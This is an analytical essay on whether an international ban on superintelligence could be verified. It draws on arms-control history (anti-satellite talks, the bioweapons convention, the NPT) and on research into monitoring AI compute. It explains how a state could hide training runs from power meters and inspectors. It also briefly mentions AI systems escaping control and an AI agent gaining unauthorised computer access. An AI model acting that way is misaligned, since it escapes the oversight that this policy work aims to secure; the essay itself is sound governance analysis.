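Vaynman and Volpe rate each episode on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from its civilian form. Vaynman and Volpe judge this by the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly states could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and how cheaply they can adopt it. Inspectors need to look more closely at a technology that is hard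 to distinguish, and they are likely to learn about many other things when they examine one that is highly integrated.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Agreements relied on intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
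| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States sometimes accepted close inspection of a narrow range of activities. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since 1970. States reached one agreement, without verification. |

Nuclear technology shows why low integration can help. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the NPT needed inspectors. But these inspectors learn little about a country's tanks, aircraft or conventional forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They did not mention wider military risks, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

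Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". The five episodes in it are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Computer chips, high-performance computers and AI would get the same ratings, but Vaynman and Volpe left them out because they are not weapons or platforms in themselves. States have had little reason to limit such technologies, so including them would have made the results look stronger without testing the theory fairly.

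### Three attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons

Space technology began in the easiest of the four groups. Early satellites could do only a few things, and their orbits often revealed their purpose. Spy satellites usually passed over the poles so that the turning Earth would bring new territory into view. In 1969 an American analyst found that anyone who knew what to look for could usually identify a Soviet satellite from public information.

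The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but provided for no inspections of satellites or launches. American officials had considered launch inspections but decided against them. They expected to detect any large deployment by their own means, and they didn't want to give Moscow an argument for inspecting American spy satellites. Both sides also had little reason to cheat, since missiles on the ground could deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply.

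In the 1970s satellites became more manoeuvrable and took on more tasks. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also approach one to destroy it. Armies came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began to sell satellite services. Inspectors would have had to examine satellites more closely, and they would have seen more secrets.

The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79. The Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans said the shuttle would never be an anti-satellite weapon, but they could not find a good way to prove it. They also suspected that the Soviet Union might hide weapons on ordinary satellites. These arguments had stalled the talks well before the Soviet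 invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

A second attempt, in 1981–82, also failed. The Soviet Union made new proposals, but Secretary of State George Shultz turned them down because he thought a ban could not be verified. In 1984, the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might help, but they could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about American space systems.

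In the third round, from 1987 to 1989, American officials again stressed that a ban would need on-site inspectors, but again refused to risk admitting them. In the same years the two governments worked out detailed inspections for missiles, so their general hostility can't explain why they failed to agree on satellites.

A difference in military interests might explain it. The Reagan administration wanted missile defences, and a laser in orbit that could shoot down missiles might also destroy satellites. A strict ban could therefore have restricted a programme the president valued, and the claim that a ban was impossible to verify was a convenient reason to refuse one. The earlier talks are harder to explain this way, because President Carter had made a verifiable ban part of his official space policy.

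Scharre and Lamberth still count tacit restraint on anti-satellite weapons as a success, though one under threat. Even if the information problem prevents a treaty, states may hold back for their own reasons.

### The biological weapons ban

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons. An offensive programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory, and research on defence against a disease closely resembles research on spreading it. Inspectors would have had to examine laboratories in great detail to verify compliance reliably. Negotiators deliberately left verification out, partly because the Soviet Union would have rejected inspections as too intrusive.

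The United States signed anyway. It had already given up its own germ weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat, but the secret Soviet programme was enormous. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States might never have accepted the convention if it had understood Soviet intentions.

Even the discovery of the Soviet programme did not lead to inspections. Throughout the 1990s American officials were unsure whether Russia had ended all of it. Yet in 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own research on biological defence, according to a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman cite. Biotechnology companies also opposed inspections, to protect their discoveries. Another attempt to add verification failed in the early 2000s.

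The convention is an exception to the rule that states reach no agreements in the dead zone, but it supports the reasoning behind the rule. Governments could agree to the ban only by giving up on verifying compliance, and one of the main parties violated the ban on a large scale.

### How much the 29 episodes prove

The coding has a weakness in the cases that matter most. It gives chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 the same ratings: military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, armed forces use the technology little, and the civilian economy uses it widely. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals in the group where agreement is possible and biotechnology in the dead zone. They explain that governments could persuade chemical companies to accept inspectors because those companies were used to regulation and had few secrets left to protect, whereas biotechnology companies could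 not accept the exposure.

This account of the two negotiations is plausible but circular, because it groups the technologies by how the negotiations turned out and then uses the groups to explain the outcomes. An analyst with only the ratings could not have predicted that states would accept inspections for chemicals and reject them for biology.

The small groups are another problem. If states had a one in three chance of reaching an agreement on any technology in the dead zone, and the episodes were independent, they would still reach at most one agreement in five episodes about 46 percent of the time. Four failures out of five are therefore weak statistical evidence. Both episodes in the group of two come from the rivalry between the same two superpowers.

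The failures also don't all test the theory equally well. States may have failed to limit motor vehicles more because everyone finds them useful than because of any difficulty with inspectors. States also reached no agreement on three of the six technologies that are hard to distinguish but little integrated: early firearms, early long-range rockets and hypersonic vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe accept that for firearms and hypersonic vehicles they can't separate the effect of the technology from other reasons states did not want limits.

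Comparisons between talks held at the same time are more persuasive than the totals. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited missiles they could count from space, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making little progress. The same two governments, with the same level of mistrust, were able to limit weapons that each could check without entering the other's military sites.

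## Could states verify a ban inside each other's military computing centres?

None of the 29 episodes involved AI, so rating it for distinguishability and integration extends the theory beyond the cases that support it. Vaynman and Volpe do this in their conclusion. They expect military AI to be hard to tell from civilian AI, because any sign of its purpose will lie deep in its code. They also expect armies and companies to use AI so widely that inspecting one system could expose many others. An inspector would need access that states are likely to refuse, which puts AI in the dead zone.

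Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to limit how other states use AI than to limit which AI systems they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards might be tolerable for ordinary cyberattacks, but it would be too late if a system had escaped control or given its owner permanent dominance.

If a ban on superintelligence covered both companies and armies, inspectors would not have to work out whether a system was military. They would only have to tell prohibited training from permitted computing. But the same machines could still be doing commercial, military and intelligence work, so inspectors might learn about all of it. Daley places large AI computing sites somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or germ weapons.

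### What outsiders can see

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity, give off heat and need fast connections to one another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict such chips, and notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Smaller projects are much harder to spot. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts, which is what a large office building might use.

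Nobody outside a computing centre can see what its chips are computing. Climate simulations and financial models use a lot of power, as AI training does, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Programs with access to a data centre's internal measurements have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where the operator wasn't trying to evade detection. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If one large job in 1,000 broke a ban, and a program misclassified 5 percent of both legal and illegal jobs, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

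Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much a power meter can reveal about the computation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The energy used per operation depended on the type of arithmetic and the data, and varied by a factor of about 25 in their tests. The same meter reading could therefore come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones. An operator could declare one job and use the remaining energy and time for another.

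Even if inspectors can confirm that the declared job ran, and in which number format, the meter can't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's full-speed capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster type of arithmetic. The 1.16 figure is a theoretical worst case, but in a trial Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity.

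The limit falls to about 0.06 under much stronger assumptions. Inspectors would have to repeat the declared work on their own machines, know the chip's operating conditions, and be right about what kind of work an operator would hide. No method of checking those operating conditions is ready for use. The tests covered only single chips, and nobody has worked out the figure for a whole data centre. If 0.06 did apply to a site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the uncertainty would equal the output of 600 chips. At the speeds used earlier for MIRI's draft, those chips could perform 10^24 operations, the draft's main limit, in less than three weeks.

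### From chip registers to inspections

Because no single measurement is enough, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four questions:

- Did the declared AI models and their outputs really come from the declared work?
- Do those models comply with the rules?
- Do the declared jobs account for everything that known data centres did?
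- Does anyone have hidden data centres, or a large number of scattered chips?

A state that wanted to cheat would look for the question inspectors were least able to answer, so strong answers to three of the four questions wouldn't make up for a weak answer to the other.

Verification would start with a register of advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity, and officials would track it from the factory until its destruction. A server at a known place could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari rates both the register and the location check as feasible in the near term, and cites an estimate that setting up and running the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

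Inspectors could also watch the gates of known data centres to check that nobody secretly moved chips in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras that both sides could monitor, and the START treaty is a precedent.

Operators would then declare their large training runs. Governments have already required such reports. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and an American executive order required reports of large runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But both relied on the developers' own figures, which neither the EU nor the United States could independently check.

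A tamper-evident record would make a false declaration riskier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a short digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The inspecting state receives only the fingerprints. It can later select some of them and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data match the fingerprints without showing the data to the inspectors. Each side can watch the other's equipment through optical splitters, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls.

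Random checks can be effective even when there are far too many records to examine. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. But nobody has built and tested the complete device. It also depends on guards to make sure that data has no other way out, and an operator might still hide information in an AI model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly to stop the results of secret work from leaving a data centre, so it would be less useful at a military site where the results could stay in the building.

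Inspectors would need evidence from the machines to check the work itself. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors could repeat a few segments of the training to see whether they got the same result. Or the chip could produce a signed report of what software it had run, a method called attestation. Companies already sell chips with such security features, but Ansari reports that those on the H100 do not yet cover work spread over many chips, such as a large training run. No one has yet built a working prototype of a dedicated meter that counts a chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such meters would take 18 months to four years, and installing enough of them another four years.

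Governments can already send inspectors into data centres, but inspections take many staff and can't show what happens between visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with trial inspections of only the largest clusters. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers also need little new technology. Baker and colleagues leave open how well these measures would work, which depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Staff in a secret military programme might be especially unlikely to talk.

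Existing methods can therefore find and count chips, but the methods for proving what those chips compute are mostly still designs. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

### Inside a classified data centre

Suppose an intelligence agency uses one large cluster to translate intercepted messages, analyse satellite images and break codes, all of which the ban allows. The same chips could also train a forbidden model. To rule that out, an inspector might need to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. According to Daley, these details could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support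 national security work. In a war, an enemy could use that information to choose targets.

The agency would have good reason to refuse such an inspection even if it was complying with the ban. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, as nuclear inspectors do. That rule discourages obstruction, but at a site with other secrets it could lead states to mistake ordinary secrecy for cheating, as American officials did with Saddam Hussein's palaces.

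An agency could expose fewer secrets by moving its AI chips to a building with no other secret equipment. Inspectors could then count chips and watch the doors without seeing radar or weapons laboratories. Separating AI chips from other computers would also make monitoring more accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a mixture of chips makes monitoring harder. Moving the chips wouldn't, however, hide what they were computing.

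*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to keep that secret too. Secure devices attached to the chips would record what the chips did. A military data centre could then be completely cut off from outside networks and release only short, verifiable statements that it had complied. This would be the closest equivalent to the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory.

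The scanner's task was easier because it measured the size of a solid object. Both governments can trust a device that reports on software only if they believe nobody has tampered with its circuits. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. Armies would also worry that the device could spy on them. Some versions could switch off the chips, and few generals would give a rival any control over that.

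The devices also couldn't provide any information about a data centre that didn't have them. Inspectors would still need the chip register, satellites and spies to look for secret sites. Chips that disappeared before the register began would be especially hard to trace.

### Three inspections or seven?

Even if the technology worked, governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to settle this when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake using instruments alone, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed about how to conduct them. The treaty they signed later that year left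 underground tests legal.

Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Science could not settle the choice between them. In a hypothetical year with 50 suspicious tremors, one of them a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would find the test 6 percent of the time with three visits and 14 percent with seven. Intelligence could improve those odds, but a president would still have to judge what chance was high enough.

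He argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can speed up this cycle. An AI program that searched records for a forbidden training run might also reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments. A rival could store the records and study them again years later with better programs.

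This cycle is a risk but not inevitable, as the missile scanner showed. Daley wants AI monitoring to reveal as little beyond compliance as the scanner did, a quality he calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that any system could achieve this against a determined state. He also recommends that experts from different countries test monitoring methods together before governments fix their positions. Scientists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though he thinks there isn't that much time with AI.

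The agreement Daley has in mind would only give warning of large training runs, so if monitors missed one, the other side would lose some time to prepare. Under a ban on superintelligence, a single missed run might decide the contest, so governments would probably demand much more certainty and find the cycle harder to escape.

### Is a near-total ban easier to check?

A supporter of a ban could reply that a ban makes the inspectors' job simpler. If nearly all large runs are illegal, inspectors only need to find a run. They don't need to know what it is for or check it against its declaration, as they would if large runs were legal.

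The reply is most convincing when the chips are switched off. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, operators must power down any AI chips whose use inspectors can't adequately verify, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that the chips are off. Inspectors learn little from a switched-off chip beyond its existence and location, so this avoids most of the conflict between detection and secrecy, though the army can no longer use the chips.

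Verification is much harder if the army can keep running its existing models, as the draft otherwise allows. A busy cluster is then normal, so inspectors have to find out what it is running. The table compares the possibilities for a military site.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish | What else they may learn | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips stay off | That no chip is running | How many chips there are, and where | All use of those chips |
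| Existing models may run, but no large training | That none of the work is forbidden training | What the army uses AI for, and how much | New large models |
| Large training runs are legal if declared | That each run matches its declaration | The size and timing of new models, as well as the above | The ability to surprise its rival |

A low limit also covers projects that are hard to detect. Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the main limit in MIRI's draft. A state could reach that limit with only 128 H100s running for three months, and those chips would fit in a single room.

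However, inspectors might not have to catch every violation. If superintelligence needs far more than the limit of 10^24 operations, a state could exceed that limit several times over and still be a long way from a dangerous system. This safety margin would let inspectors concentrate on large projects. But the size of the margin is unknown and shrinks as training becomes more efficient, so two governments could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether the monitoring was good enough.

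A near-total ban is easier to verify only if it shuts down most large AI computing, including the uses that armies already value. Armies would give up less under a ban that allowed those uses, but verifying it would depend on devices that can inspect classified work without revealing it.

### Catching a run before it ends

Inspectors would have to find a forbidden training run while it was still going on. If monitors discover a run only after someone has copied the model, Daley writes, they provide "information, not a warning". Someone can copy a finished model onto a portable drive, and the owner can hand over one copy while hiding another. Although inspectors can watch a missile being destroyed, they can't confirm that every copy of a file is gone.

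The time inspectors have to catch a banned run depends on how many chips the cheating state uses. At the chip speeds used for MIRI's draft, a run of 10^26 operations would take nearly four months on 10,000 H100s but only about 12 days on 100,000. Inspectors who came once every 90 days, on unpredictable dates, would always arrive during the longer run but would arrive during the shorter one only about 13 percent of the time.

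A reliable record would show states afterwards what had happened, but it would not let them recall the model. Daley therefore calls for monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance by both sides. At a classified site, that requires either permanent inspectors or a device that can raise an alarm without the host government's permission. The alarm must also come early enough for states to respond. Twelve days might be enough to cut off a building's electricity if the host cooperated, but it is very little time for two nuclear powers to settle a dispute about what was happening inside.

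Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. If inspectors could account for most of the world's advanced chips, a state might have trouble running many copies in secret. That would help if the danger came from thousands of copies doing research together, but much less if a few copies could do serious harm, since Baker and colleagues expect small-scale use to fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors.

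## How many states have to agree?

Each additional party to a ban brings more computing centres to inspect and another government that may leave. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think a limit is more feasible when fewer states have to cooperate. A few states may be enough if they hold most of the world's military power, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, or if no other state can make the weapon, as with long-range ballistic missiles.

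Suppose a limit collapses if any essential party leaves, and each has a 90 percent chance of staying for ten years. If the parties decide independently, a limit with two essential parties has an 81 percent chance of lasting the decade. The chance falls to 59 percent with five and 35 percent with ten. In practice, governments watch one another, so one departure can prompt others, as when five countries left the mine ban within two months. A powerful member can also press the others to stay.

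Having many members doesn't in itself make a limit fragile. Nearly every country belongs to the NPT, which has lasted more than fifty years. Most of its members either could not have built a bomb or could have been stopped by stronger states. A limit needs the consent of the states that could build the weapon and that nobody else could stop. A treaty with 150 members may have only two or three of these necessary parties, and their number changes as technology spreads and power shifts.

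### Bans that the main possessors refused

Three modern treaties have many members but lack the states that matter most.

| Treaty | Members in 2026 | Major possessors outside |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | About 160 | United States, Russia, China |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | About 110 | United States, Russia, China |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

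Supporters negotiated all three treaties outside the Conference on Disarmament, the usual forum in Geneva, where any member can block a text. This let them write strict bans without the consent of the states that had the weapons, and they hoped those states would change their behaviour anyway.

Some countries stopped making land mines or cluster munitions without joining the treaties that ban them. CSIS reports that by about 2017, 41 of the more than 50 countries that had once made land mines had stopped, as had 18 of the 34 that had made cluster munitions. Those totals include both treaty members and non-members, but Argentina stopped producing cluster munitions without joining the convention. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop too, though too few orders may have been a reason.

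Other non-members changed little or later reversed the changes they had made. CSIS estimated that they may still have held 50 million land mines, and 47 states with cluster munitions had not signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In 2020 President Trump cancelled the 2014 American restriction on mines. He did not have to leave a treaty to do this, because the United States had never joined the mine ban.

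The evidence is even weaker for the nuclear ban. American officials said publicly that it would have no effect on the United States, but in a leaked October 2016 memo they warned NATO allies of "wide-ranging" effects on security relationships. They evidently expected some political pressure.

A ban on superintelligence that left out its main developers would probably achieve much less than the mine ban has. Every army that gives up mines spares some civilians, even if its neighbours keep theirs. But if 150 countries renounced superintelligence and one outsider built it and lost control, signing would not have protected the 150.

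### The nuclear bargain

The NPT is the main example of a few states that have a weapon restraining many others. As the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* explains, the treaty set up two tiers. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament and to help the others with peaceful nuclear technology, and in exchange the others promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Many of the others called this unfair, and Argentina's representatives described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed".

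States without nuclear weapons also had to sign safeguards agreements that open their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five nuclear powers have no such duty. Governments accepted this unequal treatment partly because the same rules bound their neighbours. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes the spread of nuclear weapons as many prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. He argues that the superpowers could exploit this by negotiating a combination of threats and bribes with one country at a time.

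Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) compares the superpowers to a cartel. Both superpowers had learned from early cases that an ally with its own bomb disrupts an alliance, so they wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A few determined states would comply only under coercion, and coercion works only if the superpowers cooperate, since otherwise one may shelter a state that the other is trying to punish. But coercing every state would have been too burdensome, so the superpowers needed a bargain attractive enough that most states would comply voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman support this with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the Nonproliferation Treaty or broke it.

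The end of the Cold War made such pressure easier to apply. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, rivalry between the superpowers had given hold-outs ways to evade pressure, and these disappeared when the United States became the only superpower. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, although many of them still thought it unjust.

### How much the treaty changed

CSIS summarised 13 quantitative studies of the treaty's effect. Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. All 13 faced the selection problem, because members that never wanted a bomb look the same in the data as members that joined under pressure or whose later leaders came to want one.

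The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Each observation in their data was one country in one year. They used what was known about each country to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then matched observations of members with observations of non-members that were similar, including in this estimated likelihood. If the matching worked, members and non-members had wanted the bomb about equally, so any difference in their behaviour would be due to the treaty.

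In this matched sample, a state outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14 percent chance. If those chances stayed constant and each year were independent, about half of the non-members would pursue them within a decade, compared with 11 percent of members.

The matching can use only what researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb will try to look like one that doesn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, and they found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. But nuclear programmes are secret, so historians disagree about when some of them began, and there are so few that recoding a handful of cases can change the findings of such studies. CSIS still considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible statistical one so far.

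If Coe and Vaynman are right, the effect was also partly due to the superpowers that enforced the treaty. The same treaty might have achieved much less if nobody had been willing to punish violators.

### Binding the leaders too

The NPT did not require the five nuclear-armed states it recognized to disarm first, and more than half a century later all five still have their arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union could support the treaty because it preserved their advantage over everyone else. A ban on superintelligence that covered armed forces would bind the leading states from the first day. They would have no system to destroy, since nobody has built one yet, but they would give up their lead and the hope of building one.

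The NPT is therefore weak evidence about whether the leading states would accept a ban, and the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are closer precedents. The NPT is more useful for judging what could happen afterwards, when two leading states had accepted limits and wanted everyone else to follow. They would have a strong motive to work together, because a third country's superintelligence would threaten both. They would also be asking others to follow the same rule they did, so Argentina's complaint would lose much of its force.

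They would still need something to offer. The NPT offered civilian nuclear technology, which can bring a country closer to a bomb. Chips and access to permitted AI would be the obvious equivalents, and they too could help a recipient that later decided to cheat.

### Who could build it today

Scharre and Lamberth observe that AI is widely available for civilian use, so a limit on military AI in general would need many participants. Far fewer countries could train the largest models. The leading developers are almost all American or Chinese. Britain has an important laboratory in Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it.

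VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A ban would therefore need China's agreement, but that could be hard to get, because Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated than the training of models. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the processors that Nvidia designs. TSMC's most advanced production lines need lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Taiwan and the Netherlands would therefore matter to a ban even if neither tried to build superintelligence.

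China is trying to depend less on these suppliers. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence because it was building its own supply, and that China was probably many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His government sets the export limits, so he has a reason to say they are working. If China catches up in chipmaking, Washington and its allies will no longer be able to keep advanced chips from a third country without Beijing's help.

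Countries that host data centres also matter. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. A state that had promised to limit its own computing power could rent more abroad, so inspectors would also need access to data centres in the host countries.

### Why the number of necessary parties could grow

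An agreement between the two leading states would be enough only while nobody else could train a superintelligence. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first superintelligence would take 10^28 operations to train, 100 times as many as the 10^26 run used in earlier examples, and that the computation needed falls threefold each year, as in the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite. It also assumes a run of about four months on H100 chips at their 2025 price, and leaves out the cost of buildings, electricity and staff.

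| When the run starts | Operations needed | Chips | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^28 | 1 million | $31 billion |
| In four years | 1.2 × 10^26 | 12,000 | $390 million |
| In eight years | 1.5 × 10^24 | 150 | $5 million |

At first only the richest states and companies could pay. Four years later dozens of governments could, and after eight years many universities could too. The true requirement may be much larger or smaller than 10^28, which would change the dates but not the trend. Cheaper and faster chips would bring the dates forward. Limits on research would delay them, as would a register of chips that kept most of the supply under the two leaders' control.

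Developers can also help more countries build strong AI models by publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download. A country without the chips to train such a model can still run it, modify it and study how it works. Nobody can recall the copies, so every strong model released before a ban leaves more governments closer to building the next one.

A ban would not need the agreement of every state that became able to build superintelligence, because the United States and China could threaten or pay many of them to hold back. That would be much harder with nuclear-armed states such as Russia and India. It would also be harder if the United States and China fell out, since a government under pressure from one could turn to the other, as hold-outs from the NPT did in the Cold War.

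The nuclear regime faces a similar strain. *Durable institution under fire?* points out that the NPT had most of its success when there were two superpowers or one, and warns that the rise of China and the resurgence of Russia could weaken it. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* expects a three-way arms race to weaken it too, because cooperation between the superpowers has always supported the treaty. An AI agreement would need only two parties at first, but they are already rivals, and the agreement might have to last for decades.

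### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about superintelligence. The Chinese government's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise nearly match. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange in November, and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

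Bessent described more ambitious aims before the November summit. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Even the warning channel needs work before it can operate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. McGuire said the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship could support.

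Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials had held the dialogue's November round by then.

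On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Xi called for coordination on safety. Trump seems to have ruled out a worldwide ban, though he may be open to a private understanding with Xi. The two expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

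The other recent agreement is between the US government and American companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as self-policing by the companies. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

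Neither the dialogue nor the accord requires the Pentagon, the Chinese army or any intelligence agency to limit the AI it trains, report a training run or admit an inspector. The understanding that Bessent described comes closest to binding armed forces, but it covers only how they use AI. An army could develop a superintelligence without breaching that understanding, as long as a person took part in the decision to launch each major operation.

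## Can stigma hold a ban on a useful weapon?

A government may forgo a weapon, even without a treaty or inspectors, because it considers the weapon illegitimate. Such a judgement, when shared, is a stigma, and it is called a taboo when people feel it is nearly absolute. If stigma can restrain a government that would gain from a weapon and has no retaliation to fear, Royse's rule leaves out something important.

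Scharre and Lamberth doubt that stigma can hold such a ban, because they think only the fear of reprisals restrains an army in the heat of war. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, accept that this fear matters but argue that it can't by itself explain when states have held back. They ask why it worked so much better for gas in the Second World War, when Britain and Germany could also expect retaliation for firebombing cities and sinking merchant ships but did both anyway.

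### What a taboo does

*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) defines a norm as a shared expectation about right and wrong behaviour, and a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition. The nuclear taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons would be wrong. A country may have other reasons not to use them, so a long record of non-use doesn't prove that anyone holds that belief.

The most direct effect of the nuclear taboo is to discourage governments from using nuclear weapons first. It also leads officials to put nuclear arms in a separate category, "weapons of mass destruction", and to believe that a civilised state does not use anything in that category. During the 1991 Gulf War, people condemned Saddam Hussein with phrases such as "only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons".

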